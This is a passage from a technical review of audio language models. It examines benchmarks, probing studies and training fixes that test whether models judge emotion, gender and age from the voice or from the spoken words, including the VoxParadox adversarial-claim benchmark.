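|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | none | 15.7% | none | 32.6% |

The large gap between 96.6% and 34.9% is weak evidence that the model relies more on words than on voice. With neutral transcripts the right answer is always "neutral", so the 96.6% is just how often the model said "neutral", and a program that always gave that answer would score 100%.

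Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.9% is more informative. It is about twice the majority baseline, so the model did use the sound, and it may not be far below what people can do. Listeners to CREMA-D, one of the five corpora behind this condition, chose the emotion the actor had been told to express on 40.9% of clips. They had six options, while the sample item in LISTEN has eight. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that current models largely "transcribe" is too strong for this model and condition.

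Their breakdown by emotion shows a bias towards "neutral". From the recording alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 88% of the neutral clips, 40% of the angry ones and 39% of the sad ones, but only 8% of the surprised ones and 6% of the disgusted ones. It called 43% of the angry clips and 55% of the sad clips neutral.

Qwen2.5-Omni's results are clearer evidence that text can interfere with recognizing emotion from the voice. On neutral sentences, the model scored 34.0% from the recording alone and 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The transcript repeats words already in the recording, so it adds no information about the emotion. Part of the drop may come from the wording of the question, because some templates for the combined setting include an instruction to consider the words as well as the delivery.

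When the words and the voice agree, Gemini 2.5 Pro does about as well with the transcript as with the recording, much as in AIR-Bench. When they conflict, no model beat the 39.0% majority baseline by more than chance could explain. The margin of error would be about five points even if all 381 questions counted toward a single score.

All five audio models scored below the 32.6% majority baseline on wordless sounds, and the best two reached 22.7%. The questions may partly explain these low scores. One published item asks which emotional tone the "literal meaning of this statement" conveys, but the clip is a laugh, which has no literal meaning. The label is "excitement" and the model answered "happiness", but IEMOCAP's evaluators often split between those two emotions. Balanced accuracy, which Chen and colleagues do not report, would also help to show whether the models scored below the baseline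 because they ignored the sound or because they spread their answers over more emotions than the labels did.

### Words that lie about the voice

VoxParadox, by Pang and colleagues, contains 2,000 synthetic clips in which the speaker makes a false statement about their own voice. For example, a speaker who sounds male says "Being female, I feel empowered to contribute to society in meaningful ways", and the question is "What is the speaker's gender?"

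To make a clip, the team chose a true label and a conflicting false one. GPT-4o then wrote a line that asserted the false label without mentioning the true one, and a speech synthesiser read the line in a voice that fitted the true label. Both labels appear among the answer options. Of the ten tasks, each with 200 clips, three cover gender, age and emotion, and none covers accent. The other seven cover pitch, volume, speed, vocal range, intonation, speaker identity and the number of speakers.

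The team set the voice differently for each attribute. Whisper's transcript of every clip had to match the script exactly, which confirms the words but not the voice. People then judged a sample of 20 clips per task.

| Attribute | How the team fixed the voice | Extra check | Listeners' answers that matched the voice label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | a synthetic voice whose listed gender is the true label | none | 100% |
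| Age | a synthetic voice whose listed age group is the true label | none | 61.1% |
| Emotion | GPT-4o's speech synthesiser, aiming for the true emotion | an emotion classifier had to agree | 60.9% |

Across all ten tasks, listeners' answers matched the voice label 80.9% of the time when the question was about the vocal delivery, and the false label 88.7% of the time when it was about what the words claimed.

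Pang and colleagues scored models on accuracy, the share of answers that match the voice, and adversarial-label agreement, the share that match the false claim. If a model names the claimed gender on 190 of 200 clips and the speaker's actual gender on the other ten, its accuracy is 5% and its agreement is 95%. Low accuracy with high agreement means the model is following the words, whereas a model that cannot hear the difference and guesses would score near chance on both.

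Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 15.33%, and the models chose the adversarial label, the false answer suggested by the words, 64.34% of the time on average. Guessing would give 27.5% accuracy, since gender has two options and the other tasks have four. Chance agreement with the adversarial label is higher because the *VoxParadox* dataset card (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) lists two false answers for each question in the four comparison tasks. If both are always among the options, guessing would give about 37.5% agreement. The models therefore chose the answer that matched the voice well below chance, and answers that matched the words well above it.

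For gender, age and emotion separately, accuracy averaged 20%, 11% and 11%. The contrast with AIR-Bench is stark for several models.

| Model | Gender, AIR-Bench | Gender, VoxParadox | Age, AIR-Bench | Age, VoxParadox | Emotion, AIR-Bench | Emotion, VoxParadox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.7% | 3.0% | 23.1% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 14.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 75.9% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 9.0% | 61.1% | 79.0% |
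| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.8% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 1.5% | 54.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 91.1% | 4.5% | 36.9% | 17.5% | 62.2% | 0.5% |

Qwen2.5-Omni can tell most men's voices from women's, but it was wrong about 98% of the VoxParadox speakers. A good score on ordinary clips does not predict whether a model will follow the words or the voice when they disagree.

There are exceptions. Kimi-Audio scored 79.0% on emotion, higher than the listeners' 60.9%. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 99.0% on gender but 0% on emotion, and was the only model whose accuracy exceeded its agreement with the false claims (30.85% against 29.80%). Pang and colleagues suggest that its encoder, which learned to match audio with text descriptions, makes it rely less on the transcript. SALMONN's agreement was low (22.45%) because many of its replies were unreadable.

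### Playing the clips backwards

Low accuracy on VoxParadox could mean that a model cannot judge the voice or that the words override its judgement. Pang and colleagues reversed the recordings to distinguish these two explanations. Backwards speech is unintelligible but keeps its pitch, loudness and timbre (the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch). For tasks that depend on order, such as intonation, they also reversed the options and labels.

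| Model | Accuracy, forwards | Accuracy, reversed | Agreement with false claim, forwards | Agreement with false claim, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.40% | 38.80% | 68.50% | 28.90% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.85% | 33.6% | 29.80% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.85% | 35.0% | 70.25% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.00% | 41.2% | 69.55% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.60% | 43.9% | 81.55% | 25.9% |
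| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.70% | 39.9% | 60.45% | 21.0% |

Accuracy rose for every model in the table, most for GPT-4o Audio. It rose only slightly for Audio Flamingo 2, as expected for a model that already relied less on the words.

Audio Flamingo 3 could have gained about 10 of its 21 points without using the voice, because a model that guessed once the misleading words were gone would score 27.5%. The other 11 points are well outside the margin of error of about two points, and they show that the model can get some information from the sound when no words compete with it.

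These scores are still far below the listeners' 80.9% on the forward clips. Reversal may account for some of the gap, because models have rarely, if ever, been trained on backwards speech. It also turns a falling pitch into a rising one, which could change the emotion a clip conveys. A neutral sentence in the same synthetic voice would make a cleaner comparison, because it would remove the false claim and keep normal speech.

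### Can the clips bear the conclusion?

The voices are synthetic, so a model's failure might reflect odd-sounding speech. Pang and colleagues reply that synthesis lets them control the voice precisely, and that their listeners confirmed the result. This is convincing for gender, since every listener's answer matched the label. A version of Audio Flamingo 3 that the team retrained on other data also reached 100% on gender, so the clips contain cues to gender that a model can use.

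The reply is weaker for age and emotion. The team takes a voice's listed age group as a guarantee of its true age, but nearly 40% of the listeners' answers did not match it. Taking the majority answer for each clip raised the match to 75.0% for age but not for emotion, where it was 60.0%. Pang and colleagues attribute the lower figures to natural human variability rather than to flaws in the clips. Either way, a model that judged these voices as most people do would score around 60% on emotion.

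The human check is also small. Each task had at most 20 clips, so a majority match of 60% has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Some results are probably based on fewer clips, because figures such as 88.9% cannot come from 20.

A further problem with emotion is that the team kept a clip only if a classifier's top answer matched the intended emotion. This could favour clips that sound emotional to a machine but not to people. The team sensibly ran the classifier on reversed audio so that the words could not influence it, but the listeners' 60.9% suggests that the filter let many doubtful clips through.

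Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, used a Gemini model to judge whether VoxParity's synthetic clips conveyed the intended cue. The model agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips that both had judged. Pang and colleagues' classifier is a different kind of model and may not be as unreliable, but benchmark builders should measure an automated judge's agreement with listeners before relying on it.

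None of this explains the models' low scores. Even on emotion, nine of the 12 models scored 6% or less, while listeners scored about 60%. Doubtful labels could move a model's score towards chance, but they would not make it repeatedly choose the claimed emotion.

### When following the words is reasonable

People rarely say "Being female" in a voice that sounds male, and even more rarely say that they are speaking with a rising tone. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that VoxParadox is a stress test, meant to complement tests on natural recordings rather than replace them, and recommend reporting both scores.

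The rarity of such contradictions leads to a more serious question, which is whether a sensible listener would always side with the voice. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally common to begin with. The speaker's statement is right with probability *w*, the impression from the voice is right with probability *v*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the words are right is

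*w*(1 − *v*) / (*w*(1 − *v*) + *v*(1 − *w*))

If people describe their own gender correctly 99% of the time and the voice gives the right impression 98% of the time, the words are right in 67% of cases where the two disagree. The rule is to trust the more reliable source. For age, this favours the words even more strongly, because most people know how old they are and a voice is only a rough guide.

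Words are less reliable when speakers have a reason to mislead, as when a child claims to be an adult on a betting line or a caller pretends to be someone else. If only 80% of statements are true, the words are right in 7.5% of the cases where they conflict with the voice. Emotion is a separate case because people routinely say "I'm fine" when they are not.

The wording of the question also matters. The sample items in VoxParadox ask "What is the speaker's gender?" and "How does the speaker feel in the recording?", without telling the model to ignore what the speaker says. The team gave clearer instructions to the people who checked the clips, asking them for the attribute that the vocal delivery conveyed. For gender, a speaker's own description may even be the better answer, since a person's gender can't be determined from their voice alone. Adding "Judge only from the sound of the voice,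 not from what the speaker says" would separate models that use the words because the question allows it from models that can't ignore them even when told to.

Some evidence suggests that models do not weigh audio and text by reliability. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) examined conflicts between recordings and written text. Four models answered 77–97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, but all of them sometimes followed contradictory text, and did so far more often than a cascade choosing between two texts. A model that weighed its sources by reliability would follow the text less as its understanding of the audio improved, but the study did not find this pattern. The study tested speech understanding rather than voice judgments, so the parallel is only suggestive.

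Another weakness of VoxParadox as a listening test is that the spoken claims are always false. A model that never chose the claimed option would score 100% on gender without using the voice at all, and 33% on age and emotion, where chance is 25%. A developer could train this habit into a model by accident, for example by using many contradictory clips. A test that mixed true claims, false claims and neutral sentences in the same voices would expose the habit, because it would fail on the true claims. It would also show how much false claims lower a model's score and how much true claims raise it.

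### Tests on later models and real voices

The 12 models in VoxParadox date from 2025 or earlier. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar test of six audio models on 3,594 items. Each model receives a recording with a transcript that contradicts it, such as a female voice with a transcript that identifies the speaker as male. The recordings come from existing corpora of human speech, so synthetic voices cannot explain the results.

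Excluding SALMONN, the models followed the text on an average of 78% of mismatched items, or 86% without the sarcasm items. These models include Audex, which has 30 billion parameters, and two models whose encoders are not from the Whisper family, so neither small size nor Whisper encoders explain why they follow the text.

Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether each model could do the task from the recording alone before trying to explain its behaviour. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 got 9.9% on emotion, below the 12.5% chance level, and SALMONN got 45.3% on the two-way speaker question. A model that cannot recognise the emotion in a voice can only use the text, so when it follows the text, that does not show that the text overrode the voice. VoxParadox does not include this check for each task, although the reversed clips partly serve the same purpose.

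The differences between models were small enough to need careful interpretation. On speaker identity, the rates of the other five models spanned eight points, but pairwise tests found no significant differences among them.

Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026, including current commercial voice agents, with a design that avoids false claims. The words stay the same while the sound changes, and the correct response depends on the sound. For example, a caller tells a debt collector, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." If she is sobbing, the agent should offer a hardship review instead of taking the payment.

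This design turns the cascade into a formal test. Each system handles every call twice, once from the recording and once from the exact transcript. The difference between the two scores is what the recording added. A cascade goes through the same procedure, and its difference captures effects that have nothing to do with the voice, such as words that the recogniser misses. A system passes if

(its score with audio − its score with text) − (the cascade's score with audio − the cascade's score with text)

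is reliably above zero. Suppose that a system scores 0.50 with audio and 0.38 with text, while the cascade scores 0.34 and 0.36. The result is 0.12 − (−0.02) = 0.14, and whether that counts as a pass depends on the margin of error.

Of the 23 systems that could also run on text, 11 passed. Across all 28 systems, the median score with audio was 0.34, the same as the cascade's. On calls where the voice should change the outcome, many current products therefore still do no better than a transcript would allow.

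A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a failure to name an emotion, because the system must also know what to do about the sobbing. Almost all the passes came from calls in which the instructions stated the rule. On those calls, 18 of the 23 systems had an advantage over the cascade that was clearly above zero. Only one system did when it had to work out that the caller's state mattered.

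## Finding where voice information is lost inside the model

When Qwen2.5-Omni calls a man's voice female because he claims to be a woman, we can't tell from the answer which part of the model failed. The audio encoder may have dropped the cues to his gender, the projector may have weakened them, or the language model may have received them intact but relied on his words instead. A better encoder would help only in the first case. Researchers look for the failure with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a label such as gender from a model's internal activations.

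### How to probe a model

To probe a model for gender, a researcher runs labelled clips through it without changing its weights. Each layer produces a vector for every slice of the recording, and the researcher averages these over time to get one vector per clip per layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on some of the clips to predict "male" or "female" from the vector, and tests it on the rest. A linear probe gives each class *c* the score w_c · h + b_c, where h is the clip's vector and w_c and b_c are learned, and picks the class with the highest score.

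Repeating this at every layer shows how far into the model the cue can still be read. The accuracies below are invented examples for a gender test where chance is 50%.

| Failure | Middle of encoder | End of encoder | After projector | Language model | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder drops the cue | 95% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| The projector weakens it | 95% | 94% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
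| The language model does not use it | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 55% |

A probe can also score well through its own capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks, in which the labels are random and only the probe itself can learn them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

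For voices, the obvious control is to assign each speaker a random age band and use it for all of that speaker's clips. If a probe scores 97% on the real ages and 95% on the random ones, its selectivity is only two points, and it has mostly learned to recognise the speakers. This is a real risk because activations can identify speakers very accurately. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) picked out the right person among hundreds of known speakers 99.7% of the time from the sixth layer of Gemma-4 12B.

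For gender and dialect, they therefore used different speakers in the training and test clips. They also retrained every probe on shuffled labels. No probe can predict labels for new clips when the labels are shuffled clip by clip, so this is a weaker check than assigning a random label to each speaker. The main safeguard is therefore the separation of speakers.

### Audio Flamingo 3, layer by layer

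Pang and colleagues probed Audio Flamingo 3 on VoxParadox, whose synthetic speakers make false claims about their own voices. They saved the activations of every second layer and trained a three-layer probe for each task on that task's 200 clips, using ten-fold cross-validation.

The probes did much better than the model, which answered 16.0% of the gender questions, 10.0% of the age questions and 24.5% of the emotion questions correctly. For comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, probe accuracy was highest in the early or middle encoder layers. It was lower at the final encoder layer, the only layer whose output the language model normally receives, and often fell again at the projector. For speaker identity, probe accuracy rose through the layers of the language model, but the model's answers stayed poor.

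The gender result is weaker than it looks because a VoxParadox speaker who claims to be female always sounds male. A probe could therefore predict "male" whenever it detected the word "female", without using the voice. The emotion clips seem to allow the same shortcut, since they pair happy with sad and angry with neutral. Testing with random labels would not reveal this shortcut, because the words do predict the real labels. The pitch, volume, speed and range tasks are safer because the speaker repeats one sentence and only the sound changes.

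The team repeated the experiment on 2,000 examples per task from VoxCeleb2's celebrity recordings. They again found a large gap between the probes and the model's answers, and an advantage for the middle layers. This rules out the shortcut through false claims. But they do not mention keeping speakers separate between training and test data, so the age and gender probes may have relied partly on the celebrities' identities.

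### Does the encoder's training explain the loss?

The decline in the later encoder layers fits the idea that training for transcription makes an encoder discard voice information. Pang and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder also comes from Whisper. But they also found it in HuBERT, which is trained without transcripts to predict hidden stretches of speech, so transcription training cannot be the only cause.

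The exception was CLAP, an encoder trained to match recordings with written captions, whose probe accuracy stayed level or rose towards the final layer. Captions often describe how something sounds, so training the encoder to match them favours keeping that information. Even so, Audio Flamingo 2, which uses an encoder of this type, failed on VoxParadox's emotion questions. On the voice questions of MMSU, a broader speech benchmark, it scored 27.4%, against 37.7% for Audio Flamingo 3. Changing the encoder may preserve more information about the sound, but the rest of the model still has to learn to use it.

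*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) gives the clearest case of loss in an encoder. It compares each trained encoder with a copy that has random weights, since even an untrained network preserves some properties of the sound. On VESUS, a set of acted emotional speech, probes on Phi-4's encoder never exceeded about 52% and did worse than probes on its random copy. Three models with Whisper-type encoders reached about 70% on the same clips. Changing Phi-4's language model therefore could not fully correct its errors on VESUS, because some of the emotion information is already lost in the encoder.

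Gemma-4 12B has no separate encoder. Rahul and colleagues found that a gender probe on the model scored 99.8% macro-F1 at layer 8 and the same at the last of its 48 layers. Dialect was much harder to detect. The best score for eight American regions was 25%, about twice chance. Poor labels may account for part of the low dialect score, because the recordings were short sentences read aloud and the regions are broad.

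### Does the projector lose the cue?

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, found no serious loss at the projector. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered, so a probe could not identify the style from the words. They always tested the probe on a speaker left out of its training data. Chance accuracy is 14.3%.

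| Model | Late encoder | After projector | Last layer of the language model | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 53.7% |

Qwen2-Audio's projector multiplies vectors of 1,280 numbers by a matrix to produce vectors of 4,096, which changes how the information is laid out but need not remove any. The drop Pang and colleagues saw may be specific to Audio Flamingo 3 or to fine comparisons of pitch and volume. It may also come partly from the probes, which had only 180 training clips per round to find a pattern among thousands of numbers.

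An interface can even make emotion easier to recognise. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes one that represents speech using a selection of the language model's own text tokens. A linear probe recognised emotion from the interface's output 66.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% from averaged Whisper activations.

The gap between probes and answers in Koduru and colleagues' table arises partly because the two were tested differently. The probes classified speech into seven known styles, whereas the models described the tone in their own words and a program searched each reply for keywords. Qwen2.5-Omni called some sad speech "sleepy", which received no credit although it describes slow, quiet speech quite well.

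Qwen2-Audio kept the style slightly more readable through its last layer, but Qwen2.5-Omni used it far more in its answers. The team attributes this difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their projectors and in other parts of their training.

### Readable is not the same as used

Results differ on whether voice information survives through the language model's own layers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for age, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high in the language model's first seven layers, dropped at the eighth and ended near chance. Koduru and colleagues, however, could still identify speaking style from Qwen2.5-Omni's last layer with 74% accuracy. Both teams averaged the activations over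 the audio positions, but they used different recordings and labels, which may explain the different results.

A decline at the audio positions also doesn't necessarily mean that the information is lost, because the model's layers can copy it from the recording to the last position in the sequence, where the model produces its answer. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) probed that position. Averaged over five models and two collections of acted speech, the models named the right one of four emotions 47.4% of the time, while the probes were right 75.2% of the time.

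They then divided this gap into two parts. The model gives each option a score and normally picks the highest. The first part is what a classifier that sees only those scores can gain by learning to weigh them better, for example by correcting for a tendency to answer "neutral". The second part is what a probe on the full activations gains beyond that, from information that did not reach the option scores. These are the results for CREMA-D, always tested on new speakers.

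| Model | Own answers | Classifier on option scores | Probe on full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Phi-4 | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Most of Qwen2-Audio's loss comes from how it turns the scores into a choice, whereas most of Phi-4's is already present in the scores. The probes were trained on labelled CREMA-D clips, while the models were tested zero-shot, so some of the gap between them reflects the probes' familiarity with the corpus.

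Peng and Nuchged also tested whether the models use the information the probes read. They took two clips of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions, and copied part of the activations from one clip into the other as the model prepared its answer. Copying the part that feeds the option scores directly changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than copying a random part of the same size. Copying a part outside it, chosen because a probe could read emotion there, added at most about two points, so the emotion information there had almost no effect on the answer.

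Other interventions show that models do use some of their emotion information. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off units selected for one emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. Adding a chosen direction to a model's activations gives weaker evidence. In *Represented but Ignored*, adding an "angry" direction to Qwen2.5-Omni's activations raised its recognition of angry CREMA-D clips from 37% to 100%. But such additions also made models call some clips of the other emotion angry, so they show that the direction can control the answer, not that the model normally uses it to recognize emotion.

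### A mixer for the encoder's layers

Pang and colleagues first tried the simplest fix, giving Audio Flamingo 3's language model the outputs of two intermediate encoder layers as well as the final one. With no retraining of the language model, this raised VoxParadox accuracy only from 17.40% to 19.75%.

They then built a mixer that chooses encoder layers according to the question. A small text model reads the question and a small network turns the result into five weights that add up to 1, one each for layers 5, 15, 25 and 30 and the final layer. Each layer has its own projector, and the language model receives the weighted sum

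Z = α₅Z₅ + α₁₅Z₁₅ + α₂₅Z₂₅ + α₃₀Z₃₀ + α_final Z_final

The mixer could put most of the weight on layer 5 for a question about pitch, and on the final layer for a question about the topic. The encoder stays fixed. The team first trained the mixer and projectors, then the language model as well.

The last step was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer more strongly than a frozen copy of itself. If the copy gives "male" 60% and "female" 40% for a man's voice, the model lowers its training loss by moving to 90% and 10%. The rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option, not specifically the one that the spoken words suggest.

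| Model and training | VoxParadox, all tasks | Gender | Age | Emotion | MMSU voice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 17.40% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 37.74% |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.80% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 36.5% | 44.76% |
| Fine-tuning and mixer | 60.00% | 100% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 54.06% |
| Fine-tuning, mixer and preference training | 65.20% | 100% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 54.78% |
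| Qwen2-Audio, original | 14.85% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 34.37% |
| Fine-tuning only | 45.70% | 100% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 49.41% |
| Fine-tuning and mixer | 68.65% | 100% | 56.0% | 78.5% | 65.18% |
| Fine-tuning, mixer and preference training | 72.30% | 100% | 61.5% | 77.5% | 63.26% |

Agreement with the false claims fell from 68.50% to 22.60% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 70.25% to 15.95% for Qwen2-Audio. The mixer accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2-Audio's gender accuracy from 3% to 100%, so the final encoder layer must already have contained the information the language model needed for that task. Preference training added a few points on VoxParadox and slightly lowered Qwen2-Audio's score on MMSU.

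The team did not train on VoxParadox itself, but the training data covered all ten of its tasks. For the pitch, volume, speed and range comparisons, they altered VoxCeleb2 clips with the same signal processing they had used to build the benchmark. After training, Qwen2-Audio averaged 98.5% on those four tasks and 54.8% on the other six. It scored 98.0% on volume, where listeners matched the label 68.8% of the time, so it had probably learned to detect the processing. The gains on part of MMSU, 17.0 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 28.9 for Qwen2-Audio, are a better estimate of how far the improvement carries over to other tests. Accuracy on all of MMSU fell by 0.8 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and rose by 4.6 for Qwen2-Audio, so the repair did little damage to general speech understanding.

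### A transcript and one voice vector

TextPro-SLM, a model by Cui and colleagues, gives its language model an ordinary transcript preceded by a single vector that summarises how the person spoke, so the language model does not have to separate words from voice.

The vector comes from Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript. As Whisper writes each token, the system saves the activations of the sixteenth decoder layer. A second network rebuilds the sound's spectrogram (its energy at each frequency over time) from only the transcript and these activations. Training to reduce the reconstruction error pushes Whisper to keep the details of the voice. The system then averages the activations over the utterance and projects the result into the language model's format.

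Probe results confirm that reconstruction changed the information in the activations. With a one-layer probe, emotion recognition rose from 33.8% to 53.5% and speaker identification from 38.8% to 79.3%. Larger probes extracted considerably more from the original activations, reaching 60.7% for speaker identification, so some of the information was already present but hard for a linear probe to extract.

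The team then removed one part of the training at a time and tested each resulting model on AIR-Bench's emotion, gender and age tasks and on their own accent test.

| Version (7 billion parameters) | Emotion | Gender | Age | Accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60.5% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| No reconstruction training | 47.3% | 77.7% | 55.5% | 32.2% | 53.2% |
| No training on voice tasks | 51.8% | 28.5% | 43.6% | 16.1% | 35.0% |
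| One voice vector for every five text tokens | 57.7% | 88.8% | 66.7% | 50.2% | 65.8% |

Without training on voice tasks, the language model received the improved voice vector but could not use it, so the full score required both kinds of training. Its 51.8% on emotion probably came from the transcript. Extra voice vectors helped little except on accent, perhaps because an accent shows up in particular sounds that an average over the whole utterance blurs. Overlap between the training and test data may have raised the full model's emotion and age scores, but the version without reconstruction had the same advantage, so the 11.6-point difference between their averages is still informative.

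### Missing ability or ability not elicited

A model that improves greatly after fine-tuning may have learned a new ability, or it may have already had the ability without showing it. Pang and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of clips labeled for gender, age and emotion, which is enough to teach a new skill. One test would be to fine-tune a model on gender alone and then check whether it also gets better at recognizing age. If it does, the training probably made the model use voice information more in general.

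If a fix improves a model's accuracy without teaching it anything about the labels, that is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability. Peng and Nuchged averaged each model's option probabilities over many unlabelled clips to estimate how much it favoured each emotion, then divided by those averages to correct for the preference. For example, a model might give "neutral" 55% on average and the other three emotions 15% each. If it gives "neutral" 45% and "angry" 35% for one clip, the corrected scores are 0.82 for "neutral" and 2.33 for "angry", so the answer changes to "angry".

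This correction improved all five models on both collections by 1 to 14 percentage points. It assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, so it could make results worse in ordinary conversation, where most speech is neutral. The results on VoxParadox's reversed recordings support the same conclusion, since several models judged voices better when the words were unintelligible.

The cause of low scores also depends on the attribute. For gender, the model mostly has the information but doesn't use it, since Qwen2-Audio recovered without a new encoder or mixer. For emotion, some information is missing and some is unused, in proportions that differ between models. For age, the repaired models scored 56.5% and 61.5% on VoxParadox. Listeners' answers matched the labels only 61.1% of the time, so those clips cannot show whether the models still lack any ability.

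Accent information seems more likely to have actually been lost. Cui and colleagues trained their model on the same voice tasks with and without reconstruction, and without it the accent score was close to that of always giving the same answer. A developer who wants better accent recognition should therefore start with what the encoder preserves, whereas for gender it may be enough to retrain the language model.

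## From naming an attribute to using it in conversation

A caller says "I just bumped into my ex" in a low, unsteady voice. One model may label the clip "sad" when asked, yet reply "What a fun coincidence!" in conversation. Another may reply gently but choose "neutral" on a multiple-choice test. Recognition benchmarks miss the first failure, so researchers usually test for it by keeping the words the same, changing the voice and checking whether the reply changes appropriately.

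### Same words, different replies

*SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores written replies to 7,303 clips, of which 4,310 vary in accent, 1,289 in emotion, 1,014 in age (child or adult) and 690 in background sound. The emotion clips come from acted collections in which the same sentences recur in different emotions. The team removed clips whose words and voice were both positive or both negative, so a system that uses only the words will often reply in the wrong tone.

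Many replies could suit a clip, so a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10 based on how natural it is and how fully it takes the speaker's emotion, accent or age into account. People also rated replies to 50 clips per attribute. The team trained three systems around the same language model. One received only an automatic transcript, one the speech, and one a correct transcript followed by the true label.

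| Attribute | Transcript only | Speech | Transcript and true label | Share of the gap closed by speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 5.05 | 6.31 | 7.29 | 56% |
| Accent | 6.71 | 7.95 | 8.30 | 78% |
| Age | 6.51 | 7.11 | 7.44 | 65% |

The table shows human ratings. The last column, an additional calculation, divides the speech model's lead over the transcript-only system by the lead of the system that received the label. The speech model scored higher than the transcript-only system for every attribute. Its gain in points was largest for emotion, but that gain closed the smallest share of the gap between the transcript-only system and the system with the label. Some of the accent gap may reflect transcription errors, since only the system with the label had a correct transcript. For age, the adult clips are synthetic, so a model trained on similar material could have learned to detect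 synthesis instead of age.

A text model that received an automatic transcript and a separate classifier's guess at the emotion did better on emotion than the speech model, which had access to the whole recording. With GPT-4o as the judge, the text model scored 6.13 and the speech model 5.30.

GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.73 for emotion, 0.66 for accent and 0.47 for age. Its score for the transcript-only system on age, 4.47, may be a copying error, because it is identical to the score for emotion and far below the 6.46 to 7.22 that three other language models gave.

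SD-Eval covers only the text of a reply. ParaS2SBench, the benchmark in *ParaS2S* (2025), extends the design to spoken replies and scores both their content and their speaking style. Each neutral sentence is spoken in two contrasting styles that call for different replies. The line about the ex, for example, is spoken in surprise or in sadness, and the same cheerful reply can suit only one of the speakers. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ParaS2SBench has 2,690 items and covers emotion, sarcasm, gender and age.

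### Questions about the voice and its context

Another approach is to ask questions that seem to need both the voice and the words. *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (Wang, Sailor and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-Bench, which has 2,747 questions about YouTube clips of 10 to 60 seconds. Some ask only about the voice, such as "What is the speaker's emotion?", while others also need the context, such as "Why was the speaker happy?" A language model marks each answer from 0 to 5, and the team rescales the marks to 100. These are the scores on the longer clips.

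| System | Direct questions about the voice | Questions needing voice and context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| MERaLiON | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 62.3 | 50.9 |
| Whisper and SEA-LION (cascade) | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Whisper and Gemma 2 (cascade) | 33.3 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o was worst on the direct questions and best on the others, and Qwen2-Audio did the reverse. GPT-4o ran on Microsoft's Azure service, where content filtering stopped it from answering questions about speaker characteristics, and each refusal scored 0. Its score of 30.3 is therefore a poor measure of its ability to recognize those characteristics.

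Its score of 67.5 is weak evidence that it used the voice, though. A question like "Why was the speaker happy?" already states the emotion, and the speaker's words often give the reason. On the shorter clips, the SEA-LION cascade scored 64.4 on these questions, about the same as Gemini's 64.2.

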